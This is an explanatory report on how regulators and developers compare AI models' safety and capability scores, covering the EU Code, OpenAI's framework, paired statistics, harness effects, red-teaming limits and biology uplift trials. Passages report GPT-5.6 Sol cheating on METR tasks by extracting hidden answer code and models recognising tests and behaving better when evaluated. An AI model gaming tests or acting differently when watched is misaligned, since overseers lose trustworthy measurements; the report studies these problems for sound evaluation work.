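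The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered every new frontier model that the company planned to release, but it covered incremental updates only if their capabilities had increased by an unexpectedly significant amount. A developer can't know this without some testing, so even an exempt update needs a quick test first. Here too, a fixed threshold took priority over the comparison, so a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology needed sufficient safeguards before release even if it was no more capable than its predecessor.

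GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released that same month, had no system card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The company later added that it performed about as well as GPT-4o on standard safety tests and was not more intelligent than o3, another OpenAI model. OpenAI thus used GPT-4o as the baseline for GPT-4.1's behaviour and o3 as the baseline for its capabilities.

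In April 2025, before OpenAI made these comparisons public, the researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o behaved differently after further training. When his group trained both models on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave troubling answers to unrelated questions substantially more often, though this doesn't show that it was unsafe in ordinary use. Two models that match on standard tests can still differ under conditions those tests leave out, as used fuel and its fresh-fuel substitute did when analysts added boron to the water.

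The EU Code has an absolute test alongside the relative one. Developers have to define measurable levels of capability for each of the four named risks and decide, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable. The "similarly safe" provision does not exempt them from that decision.

### When rivals already offer the same capability

Developers sometimes argue that a release adds little risk because competitors' models can already do the same things. This argument differs from a comparison with an earlier model because it can hold even if the competitors' models are unsafe. The claim is only that the world would be about as dangerous without the release.

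The argument works best for models that anyone can download, since nobody can reliably withdraw them. The EU Code accepts a version of it. A developer need not follow the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters are publicly available. A thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But a model can be worse overall and still be better at one dangerous task, and the Code does not say how to compare capabilities in that case.

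The Code gives competitors' models a smaller role in decisions about release. When estimating a risk, developers may study what other models on the market can do. But an unsafe model can't be a safe reference model, and a developer will seldom know enough about a competitor's model to use it as one.

In a looser example of safety-case reasoning from Lee and colleagues, a new language model is considered safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as widely used models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. That conclusion requires evidence that the widely used models are acceptably safe, and their popularity isn't evidence of that. If every developer used the others' models as its baseline, all the models could pass without anyone having assessed their safety in absolute terms.

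Adding another model can increase the risk even if that model is no more capable than the rest. If each model blocks 90% of harmful requests and the failures are independent, someone with access to one model succeeds with 10% of requests, while someone who can try five succeeds with about 41%. Real failures are probably correlated, since developers use similar methods, so the actual increase would be smaller. But each developer could truthfully say that its model was no worse than the other four.

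OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a highly capable model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The last condition limits a race to the bottom, because two companies that both followed it could not keep lowering their safeguards below each other's. However, the least careful competitor can still influence everyone else's standard.

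### Approved tests and registered auditors

No public body appears to have approved a benchmark or other evaluation tool for deciding whether a general-purpose AI model is safe to release. The EU Code calls for benchmarks that are "at least state-of-the-art" but doesn't specify any. The Commission endorsed the Code as a way of showing compliance, which resembles the NRC's proposal to approve a process instead of each method. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, but publishing a tool is different from accepting its results for a particular decision.

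Rules about auditors don't fill this gap. California's AB 1405 concerns registering AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 concerns mandatory audits. An audit could establish that a developer ran the tests it claimed and reported the scores correctly, but not that those scores predict harm, unless the auditor also validated the tests. The EU Code sets qualifications for external evaluators, such as expertise in the risk and secure handling of information, but doesn't approve their methods.

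The AI Office's own evaluations may come closest to official acceptance. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler. If it tested both a new model and the earlier model used as its reference, it would be doing a confirmatory analysis, as the NRC does with its own fuel code. Developers would probably adopt the same tests, even though the AI Office would have used them for only one decision.

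## Testing a difference between two AI models' scores

Suppose a developer gives an old and a new AI model the same 200 tasks to test their skill at cyberattacks.

| | New model succeeds | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model succeeds | 54 | 6 |
| Old model fails | 18 | 122 |

The old model solves 60 of 200 tasks (30%) and the new one solves 72 (36%), a gain of 6 percentage points. Another 200 similar tasks would have given a somewhat different gain, so the developer needs to know how uncertain this one is.

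One method treats the two scores as separate samples, as if each model had faced its own tasks. The standard error of the difference is then the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, as *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) explains. Each score has a standard error of a little over 3 points, which gives 4.7 points for the difference. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points, either side of the observed difference, from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15.

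A better method compares the models task by task. Each task counts as +1 if only the new model solves it, −1 if only the old model does, and 0 otherwise. These 200 values have an average of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.34. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 200 gives a standard error of 2.4 points. The interval is now about 5 points either way, from a gain of 1.3 points to 10.7.

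Pairing helps because both models tend to solve the easy tasks and fail the hard ones. Their results correlate at about 0.74 here, so taking the difference between their scores cancels much of the luck in the choice of tasks, just as subtracting two calculations of k-effective cancels an error they share. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing generally, since it adds precision without extra testing.

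The interval excludes zero, so the new model is more capable on tasks like these. But the interval also includes gains of over 10 points, so the developer cannot claim that the new model is no more than 5 points better. With the cruder method, the developer would have found no significant difference and might have claimed that the new model was "similarly safe" under the EU Code.

Only the 24 tasks on which the models disagree show which one is better. McNemar's test, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses for paired results, ignores the rest:

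(|6 − 18| − 1)² / (6 + 18) = 5.04.

If the models were equally capable, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The tasks on which the models agreed still affect the estimated size of the gain. If the same 24 disagreements came from 2,000 tasks, the test would again give 5.04, but the gain would be only 0.6 points. A regulator that allows performance to worsen by up to a fixed amount should therefore ask for the confidence interval for the difference as well as the test result.

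Showing that two models are similar usually takes more tasks than showing that they differ. If the gain had been only 2 points and the models had still disagreed on 12% of tasks, the developer would have needed about 510 tasks to bring the top of the interval down to 5 points.

### Intervals that are too narrow

The paired calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, but benchmarks often include several tasks written from one template. Suppose the 200 tasks come in groups of ten, and the differences within each group have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, which widens the interval to 6.5 points either way, so it now includes zero. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this correction to safety tests.

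AI models also often answer the same question differently between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the standard error of 2.4 points were 40% too small, the correct value would be 4.0 points and the interval would again include zero.

A developer can measure this scatter by running each model several times on every task. *A Calibrated Instrument* also uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, much like running the baseline fuel against itself. The paper adapts a method by Kaplan, which also tests pairs with a known difference and sets the limits for "equivalent" in advance.

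Comparing many models also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Six models make 15 pairs, and if all six are equally capable, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will find 0.75 false differences on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and found that claims about their ranking were supported only when the analysis used both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

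### Scoring safety without a benchmark

In the cyberattack example, a program can check whether a model has succeeded, but many safety questions have no answer key. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, consider a Norwegian public agency that wants to choose the safest of several models for advising the public but has no Norwegian safety benchmark. They propose three requirements for a scoring tool before anyone relies on a difference between its scores. The scores must reflect a known difference in safety, depend mainly on the model under test, and stay stable when someone repeats the test.

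They tried these requirements on their own tool, SimpleAudit. An auditor model questions the model under test over several turns, and a judge model rates the conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The tool averages the ratings across scenarios and converts them to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. It also reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios rated 0, because a good average can hide a few severe failures.

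The main experiment used eight Norwegian scenarios and models from the Qwen3.5 family. The models under test had 4, 9 or 35 billion parameters, and the auditors and judges had up to 122 billion. The researchers ran each combination ten times, except those in which the auditor or judge was smaller than the model under test.

For the first requirement, they needed pairs of models that differed in safety but not in capability, so they compared the ordinary models with "abliterated" versions, which no longer tend to refuse harmful requests. They then calculated the probability that a random run of the ordinary version would score higher than a random run of the altered one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. With the two largest Qwen models as auditors and judges, the values were between 0.89 and 1.00. The lowest value had a wide 95% interval, from 0.71 to 1.00,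 because each version had only ten runs.

This is a fairly easy test, because removing refusals is a drastic change. A tool that detects it could still miss the smaller difference between two ordinary models from competing companies.

For the second requirement, the researchers measured how much the scores varied with each of the three roles. They used a statistic called partial eta-squared, which is

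variation due to the role / (variation due to the role + unexplained variation).

| Models under test | Effect of the model under test | Effect of the auditor | Effect of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and altered | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary only | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The figures in a row are not shares of a total, so they need not add up to 1. In the first row, they imply that the model under test accounted for about 2.7 times as much variation as the auditor. In the second row, which is closer to the agency's real choice, the ratio falls to about 2.2. The model under test still influenced the scores most, but the tool also had a large influence.

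To measure stability, the researchers compared averages of a few runs with the average of all ten. For ordinary models, the typical deviation fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 points with nine. This probably overstates the stability, because the nine runs were among the ten in the reference, so the two averages had to be close. If runs vary independently, a deviation of 8.3 points for one run implies that the average of ten new runs of a scenario would typically be almost 3 points from that scenario's long-run average. Averages over many scenarios would vary less.

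### Why changing the judge matters less than changing the auditor

Gautam and colleagues argue that differences between judges largely cancel when the same judge rates both models, just as a program's constant bias cancels when the same program calculates k-effective for both fuels in a comparison. The larger judges often gave different ratings, but usually only one step apart, and they seldom disagreed about whether a failure was critical. The researchers did not measure how much of this disagreement cancels, and they do not claim that all of it does.

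The smallest judge made an error that would not cancel out when comparing two models. Of the failures that GPT-5 rated severe, it rated 44% as minor or acceptable, compared with about 10% for the two largest Qwen judges. Suppose two models fail severely in 20% and 10% of scenarios. A judge that misses 44% of these failures would report 11.2% and 5.6%, shrinking the gap from 10 percentage points to 5.6.

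The choice of auditor can change the comparison because tougher questions lower some models' scores more than others. A mild auditor might give two models scores of 80 and 60, while an aggressive one might give them 40 and 38. In the experiments, using GPT-5 as the auditor removed most of the differences between the ordinary models' scores. The best auditor for finding failures can therefore be a poor one for comparing models. An auditor that is too weak also hides differences, because it puts little pressure on either model. The researchers recommend choosing an auditor suited to the capability of the models under test and fully disclosing the choice, so that others can repeat the test with a stronger one.

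They also applied the three requirements to Petri, Anthropic's tool for discovering worrying behaviour, which has 38 scoring categories. The category "concerning" passed. Scores for "unprompted bizarre behavior" depended mainly on the model under test but did not reliably separate ordinary models from altered ones, so that category failed the first requirement. Scores for "admirable" depended on the judge at least as much as on the model. These failures are evidence that the requirements can reject a bad measure.

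In a trial of the agency's decision, Borealis scored higher than Gemma 3 at all four model sizes, by 0.8, 14.2, 7.0 and 6.0 points from smallest to largest. The 0.8-point gap was within the variation between runs. On language scenarios, the largest Borealis model's average was 1.6 points better, but its rate of severe failures was 3.8 points higher, so the choice there depends on whether the agency cares more about average answers or severe failures. The largest Borealis model was the best in the trial but still not safe, because it failed severely in about 15% of all scenarios.

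The researchers say that meeting the three requirements does not prove that the scores reflect real-world safety. The tests covered only one kind of safety difference, refusal, and did not guard against models that recognise when they are being tested. Each result applies only to one set of scenarios. In another experiment, the smallest Qwen model beat the smallest Gemma model by about 6 points on Norwegian scenarios and 60 points on English ones, although the topics also differed somewhat.

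### When both models use the same harness

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two very different scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two runs used different levels of reasoning effort, but with both harnesses at the maximum level, the scores were still 62.7% and 98.6%.

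Many reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and admitted that TNW had made the same mistake. With both models in the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points instead of 92.

Using one harness for both models removes only part of the problem. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides a score into five parts:

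score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation.

The interaction is how far a model's score in a particular harness is above or below the score expected from the model's and the harness's averages. When two models share a harness, the harness effect cancels in the difference but the interactions remain. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), Kimi K3 scored about 7 points lower in the Claude Code harness than expected from the averages. A comparison with a model that had no interaction would therefore be off by about 7 points. The estimate depends on which models are in the averages, and fell to about 6 points when the researchers left one model out.

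Most interactions may be smaller. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that on its largest set of tasks, two harnesses running the same model scored within 5 points of each other in eight of twelve comparisons. But which harness scored higher depended on the model, and a 5-point difference would use up the whole increase permitted in the opening example.

The order of the models can change too. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on rules of conduct for banks. One model came first, with 93.6% of cases correct, when the harness included a reviewer, but last, with 82.1%, when the model had to search for the bank's policy. The models' confidence intervals overlapped, so this is not firm evidence that the order changed. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), adding worked examples to the prompt widened the gap between two Claude models, but only from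 one task to three. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) suggests that the harness's effect on rankings depends heavily on the benchmark, since the agreement between rankings from different harnesses ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another.

If a company sells a model inside a fixed harness, the regulator can test the two together as one product, as sold. If customers can build their own harnesses, results from several harnesses are more useful than results from one.

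### Scoring rules and faulty tasks

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, obtained three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from one evaluation. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

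This kind of error cancels only if both models cheat about equally often, and METR had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. For example, the error would not cancel if an old and a new model each solved 50 of 100 tasks honestly, but the old one cheated on 2 of the others and the new one cheated on 20.

| Treatment of cheating | Old model | New model | Gain in points |
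|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Count as success | 52% | 70% | 18 |
| Leave the attempts out | 51% | 62.5% | 11.5 |

The developer should therefore choose the rule before the test and also report the result under the alternative rules. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied on a comparison instead, judging from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. This was reasonable, but OpenAI had supplied those other scores. METR had likewise argued that an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was a "low-risk incremental improvement" on models similar to GPT-5.

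Tasks can also be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. The audit checked 138 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

If a faulty test rejects every solution, both models fail, so the task favours neither, but it does shrink the measured gain. If 40 of the 122 tasks that neither model solved in the opening example were impossible, the gain on the other 160 would be 7.5 points instead of 6. A test that accepts only the original programmer's solution does more damage, because its error would not cancel when the two scores are compared. A model that memorised this solution would pass, while a more capable model could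 fail with a different correct answer.

### Scores near the ceiling

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results also show that score differences shrink when a benchmark becomes too easy. In the Standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from none to maximum added 27.5 points to the score. In the Provider Adapter harness, it added only 1.9 points. It could have added at most 3.3, because the score was already 96.7% without reasoning.

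A benchmark at its ceiling, like a radiation detector at its maximum count, cannot register any further increase, so this error does not cancel when two models' scores are compared. The error is particularly dangerous for claims that two models are similar. OpenAI says that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. If Astra became a reference model under the EU Code, no later model could score higher on that benchmark, so every later model would pass that part of the comparison.

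Overall scores can obscure differences between models even when they are well below 100%. Suppose a benchmark has 180 easy tasks, which two models both solve, and 20 hard tasks, of which the old model solves 4 and the new one 14. The new model's overall score is only 5 points higher, but its score on the hard tasks is 50 points higher. Esposito and Zhang (2026) explain in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a task separates models best when its difficulty is close to their capability, and a task that is far too hard is as uninformative as one that is far too easy.

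Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that the top models' scores had become very close together on 29 of them. Long tasks are also scarce. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so one success or failure on these tasks changes a model's score on them by 20 percentage points. Developers should report results by difficulty. If the baseline model already scores near the maximum on a benchmark, they should not use that benchmark to show that a new model is no more capable.

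### Unequal elicitation

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in the official harness. OpenAI raised the same model's score to 38.3% by keeping its reasoning between actions and summarising long histories instead of deleting the oldest parts (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Comparing a new model that used these settings with the old published score could therefore overstate the gain by as much as 25 points.

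The opposite mistake is more worrying for a safety claim. A developer that wants to show its new model is no more capable has little incentive to find the settings that bring out the model's best performance.

Identical settings do not guarantee equal elicitation either. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so a harness that discards this reasoning may handicap them more than it handicaps competitors' models. ARC Prize prefers a shared, minimal harness because it treats every developer's model alike, while OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its products. Each approach suits a different question, and the answers can conflict, as in this invented example.

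| Set-up | Old model | New model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same minimal harness | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| Best known settings for each model | 40% | 44% | 4 |

If the permitted increase is 5 points, the new model fails in the first set-up but passes in the second. A developer should report both results and explain why the set-up it relies on is closer to how people will use the model.

The baseline model needs to be tested with the same effort as the new model. After Astra's launch, OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's published ExploitBench score from 5.5% to 11.5%, according to TNW. The higher score came from a level of reasoning that customers could not buy, and OpenAI said it was looking into reversing the change. The 6-point difference hardly matters in a comparison with Astra's 100%, but it would exceed the entire margin in a comparison that allowed 5 points.

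### Models that recognise tests

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will appear safer than it is. Suppose two models would each misbehave in 10% of real cases and 10% of the tests they don't recognise, but never in tests they recognise. If the old model recognises 20% of the tests, it misbehaves in 8% of them. If the new one recognises 70%, it misbehaves in 3% and looks 5 percentage points safer, although the two are equally safe in real use.

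The error would cancel out if both models recognised tests equally often and reacted in the same way, but newer models may be better at recognising tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude models to tell test conversations from real ones. Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 distinguished sabotage scenarios from real use more accurately than the older Opus 4.1. The institute's test software seemed to have removed most of the clues in the environment, but the tasks could still reveal that the model was being tested.

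No single number can correct for this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured test recognition in open models in six ways and found that the results were barely correlated. It recommends rewriting tests to look like ordinary use and varying their templates. For a comparison, the developer should do this for both models and check whether the difference between their scores changes. If the new model's advantage shrinks as the tests become more realistic, it probably came partly from the model recognising that it was being tested.

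### What red-team results can support

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur argues that the results support some claims and not others, and that a developer can calculate the boundary before it starts. The calculation compares two possibilities, an elevated harm rate p₁ and an acceptable rate p₀. If n independent prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that the rate is elevated change by a factor of

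[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model's true failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a result with no failures multiplies the odds of the higher rate by about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77, so the same result barely changes the odds.

Comparing two models is harder than setting a limit on one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With 520 prompts each, the chance is about 23%. If the old model's harm rate is 0.01% and the new one's is 0.1%, there is about a 56% chance that neither will give a harmful response to any of 520 prompts. The developer could then truthfully report that the test found no difference, even though the new model is ten times as likely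 to cause harm. Pairing the results by prompt would not help, because the two models would not differ on any prompt.

Skilled testers who adapt their attacks can do much better than a fixed list, but only if their method succeeds more often on dangerous models than on acceptable ones. Suppose it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed attack then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the method also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failed attack reduces those odds by only a third. GPT-5 had a similar weakness as an auditor in the SimpleAudit experiments because it lowered ordinary models' scores so far that they were hard to tell apart.

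Kaur recommends first trying the attack on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Without one, a regulator cannot tell whether an attack failed because the model is safe or because the attack is weak. The method also needs to be tried on an acceptable model.

The mathematics is simple and sound, but the sample sizes depend on assumed harm rates and on prompts being independent, and the success rates for skilled attackers are illustrative, not measured. Kaur is the only author, and the paper is a preprint. Still, the main conclusion does not depend on the exact figures. Red-teaming can show that a new model has a dangerous ability, because one reproducible failure is enough, but it can rarely show that the new model is no worse than an old one when the harmful behavior is very uncommon in both. This limit matters much less for capability tests in which models succeed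 on a third of the tasks, as in the opening example.

Test prompts also differ from real ones. Kaur found that two sets of harmful requests resembled 9,089 real user queries much less closely than each set resembled itself. But those queries came from ordinary users, so the test prompts could still be close to what attackers write.

### What the test report should disclose

Gautam and colleagues and Kaur each propose a minimum set of disclosures. Combined with the problems above, they suggest that a regulator should ask for:

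- the exact claim, the largest permitted difference, and proof that the developer fixed both before the test
- the version of each model, including any safety filters, and the evidence that the baseline is acceptable
- the harness, prompts, tools, memory settings and reasoning effort for each model, with results in more than one set-up
- the number of tasks that both models, only one model or neither solved, with a paired interval for the difference
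- which tasks share a template, and how many times each model attempted each task
- the results of comparing the baseline with itself and of a comparison with a known difference
- the scoring rule, the auditor and judge models, and the effect of changing them
- the number of cheating attempts by each model, and the result under each way of counting them
- any tasks that are faulty or that either model may have seen in training, and how many are too easy or too hard to separate the models
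- evidence on how often each model recognises the tests
- for red-teaming, the number of independent attempts, the number of harmful results, and the attack's success rate on a positive control and on an acceptable model
- who ran the test, who paid for it, and who could stop publication.

The unit of counting needs particular care. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 said that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, but there were five responses to each prompt. As Kaur notes, the rate per response is therefore unknown. It could be anywhere from 4 in 1,640 (0.2%) to 20 in 1,640 (1.2%). If one developer counted prompts and another counted responses, a comparison between their models could be wrong by a factor of five.

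METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve METR's public account of the evaluation. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight.

A regulator who has the results for every task can repeat the calculation and try other scoring rules without rerunning the models. The Ukrainian grammar study published these results for all 19 of its models, along with its test questions. If the questions from a test of dangerous capabilities were published, future models could be trained on them. The developer can instead number the tasks, publish the results by number, and show the questions to the regulator in confidence.

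## Measuring what an AI model adds to human capability

Uplift is how much better people perform with an AI model than without it. An uplift trial measures this by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model and comparing their results. A benchmark can show that a new model solves more cyberattack tasks than an old one, but not how much more a person could do with the new model, since people may ask the wrong questions, misread the answers or fail at the parts of a job that happen away from the computer.

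Without random assignment, the comparison could be misleading. If the most determined people are the ones who choose to use AI, they will do better than the rest even if the model is useless. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and a confidence interval can account for those.

Organisations use the word "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance, while Britain's AI Security Institute applies the word to harmful tasks carried out by bad actors. OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, with no people involved. A regulator who reads that a model gives "no uplift" should therefore ask what the developer compared.

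### What the control group may use

Suppose 20% of novices complete a difficult task when they have the internet and a new model. The uplift depends on what the control group had.

| Control group's help | Control group's success | Uplift in points | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15 | What do the internet and the model add together? |
| Internet only | 12% | 8 | What does the model add to what people can already look up? |
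| Internet and an earlier model | 18% | 2 | What does this release add to the last one? |

A developer could truthfully report any of the three figures. Anthropic argues for measuring AI against the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. Using an earlier model as the control is closer to the EU Code's "similarly safe" test and allows the same drift over successive releases.

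An internet-only control is also becoming harder to arrange. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines increasingly include AI, and that control participants may use AI tools after hours or talk to people in the other group. If a tenth of the internet-only group in the example secretly used the new model, the group's success rate would rise from 12% to 12.8% and the measured uplift would fall from 8 points to 7.2, making the model look safer than it is.

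### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with practical laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

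An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from. The researchers had registered their main outcome, completion of three core tasks, in advance.

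Four people with models (5.2%) and five with the internet only (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). There were only nine successes in total, and two more among the participants with models would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The interval for the three core tasks together also ends at 2.62, by coincidence. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. This analysis was not in the registered plan, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

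### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

The main result is compatible both with AI making no difference and with AI more than doubling the success rate. When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.15. A separate group of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, a ratio of 2.25. Both ratios are inside the interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result does not exclude the relative effect the trial was meant to detect.

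The trial does exclude the expected effect in percentage points. A standard method for small counts gives an interval for the difference from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7, whereas the planners had assumed a gain of nearly 22 points and the forecasters 15. The relative and absolute results differ because so few people succeeded in either group that even a doubling would be a small change in points. A developer could cite this trial to support the claim that the models enable no more than 10 extra novices in every 100 to succeed, but not the claim that they at most double the number who succeed.

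Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. A regulator should therefore set the largest acceptable uplift beforehand, like the non-inferiority margin in a drug trial, and check whether the whole interval lies below it. These results would pass if the limit were three times the baseline but fail if it were twice.

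Other results point towards a modest benefit. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On one of these, the rates were 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference on that task was larger (79.7% and 62.5%) and statistically significant. But leaving out the other participants partly undoes the random assignment, and testing several tasks raises the chance of a false finding. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but the same people took part in many of the steps, so this is much weaker evidence than 21 separate trials would be.

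The estimate of 1.42 also applies only to conditions like those in the trial. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so participants did not have to complete a whole project. Real users may have more practice with AI than four hours of training provides, and 40% of the participants who had access to models never gave them an image to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

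Some developers have treated inconclusive evidence as a reason for caution. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic describing its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as "a precautionary and provisional action". Under this approach, a small trial with a wide interval cannot justify removing a safeguard.

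### Anthropic's trials and their threshold

Few developers had published an uplift trial by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven companies, listed a trial only for Anthropic, with 8 to 10 people in each group.

Anthropic described a later trial in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a plan for a demanding virology task, and nobody carried the plans out. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The trial used "helpful-only" versions of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse harmful requests.

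| Who wrote the plans | Number of plans | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 in the group using Mythos Preview would be notable, and the group's average was not that low. People using the model still wrote significantly better plans than a control group of six who had only the internet.

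The threshold is an absolute limit on how well people do with the model, regardless of how the control group does. If people averaged 2.0 failures with only the internet and 1.7 with a model, the model would cross the threshold despite adding very little. If they averaged 12 with only the internet and 2.0 with the model, it would not cross the threshold despite a very large uplift. An absolute limit makes sense if the main concern is whether people end up with a workable plan, but a developer that reports only whether a model crossed the limit has not reported the model's uplift.

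The trial also shows how much the result can depend on which earlier model is used for comparison. Mythos Preview reduced the average number of failures by 2.3 compared with Opus 4.6, but by only 1.3 compared with the older Opus 4.5. People with Opus 4.5 had four days to use their 16 hours, while the others had three, and Anthropic acknowledges that different conditions may explain some of the differences. If conditions or chance can make Opus 4.5 look better than Opus 4.6 by one failure, an improvement of 1.3 is not very reliable.

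In June 2026, Anthropic published results for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. The company reported significant uplift for non-experts in a chemical exercise with an internet-only control group. In a biological exercise, however, five teams rated their own uplift, mostly as moderate to high.

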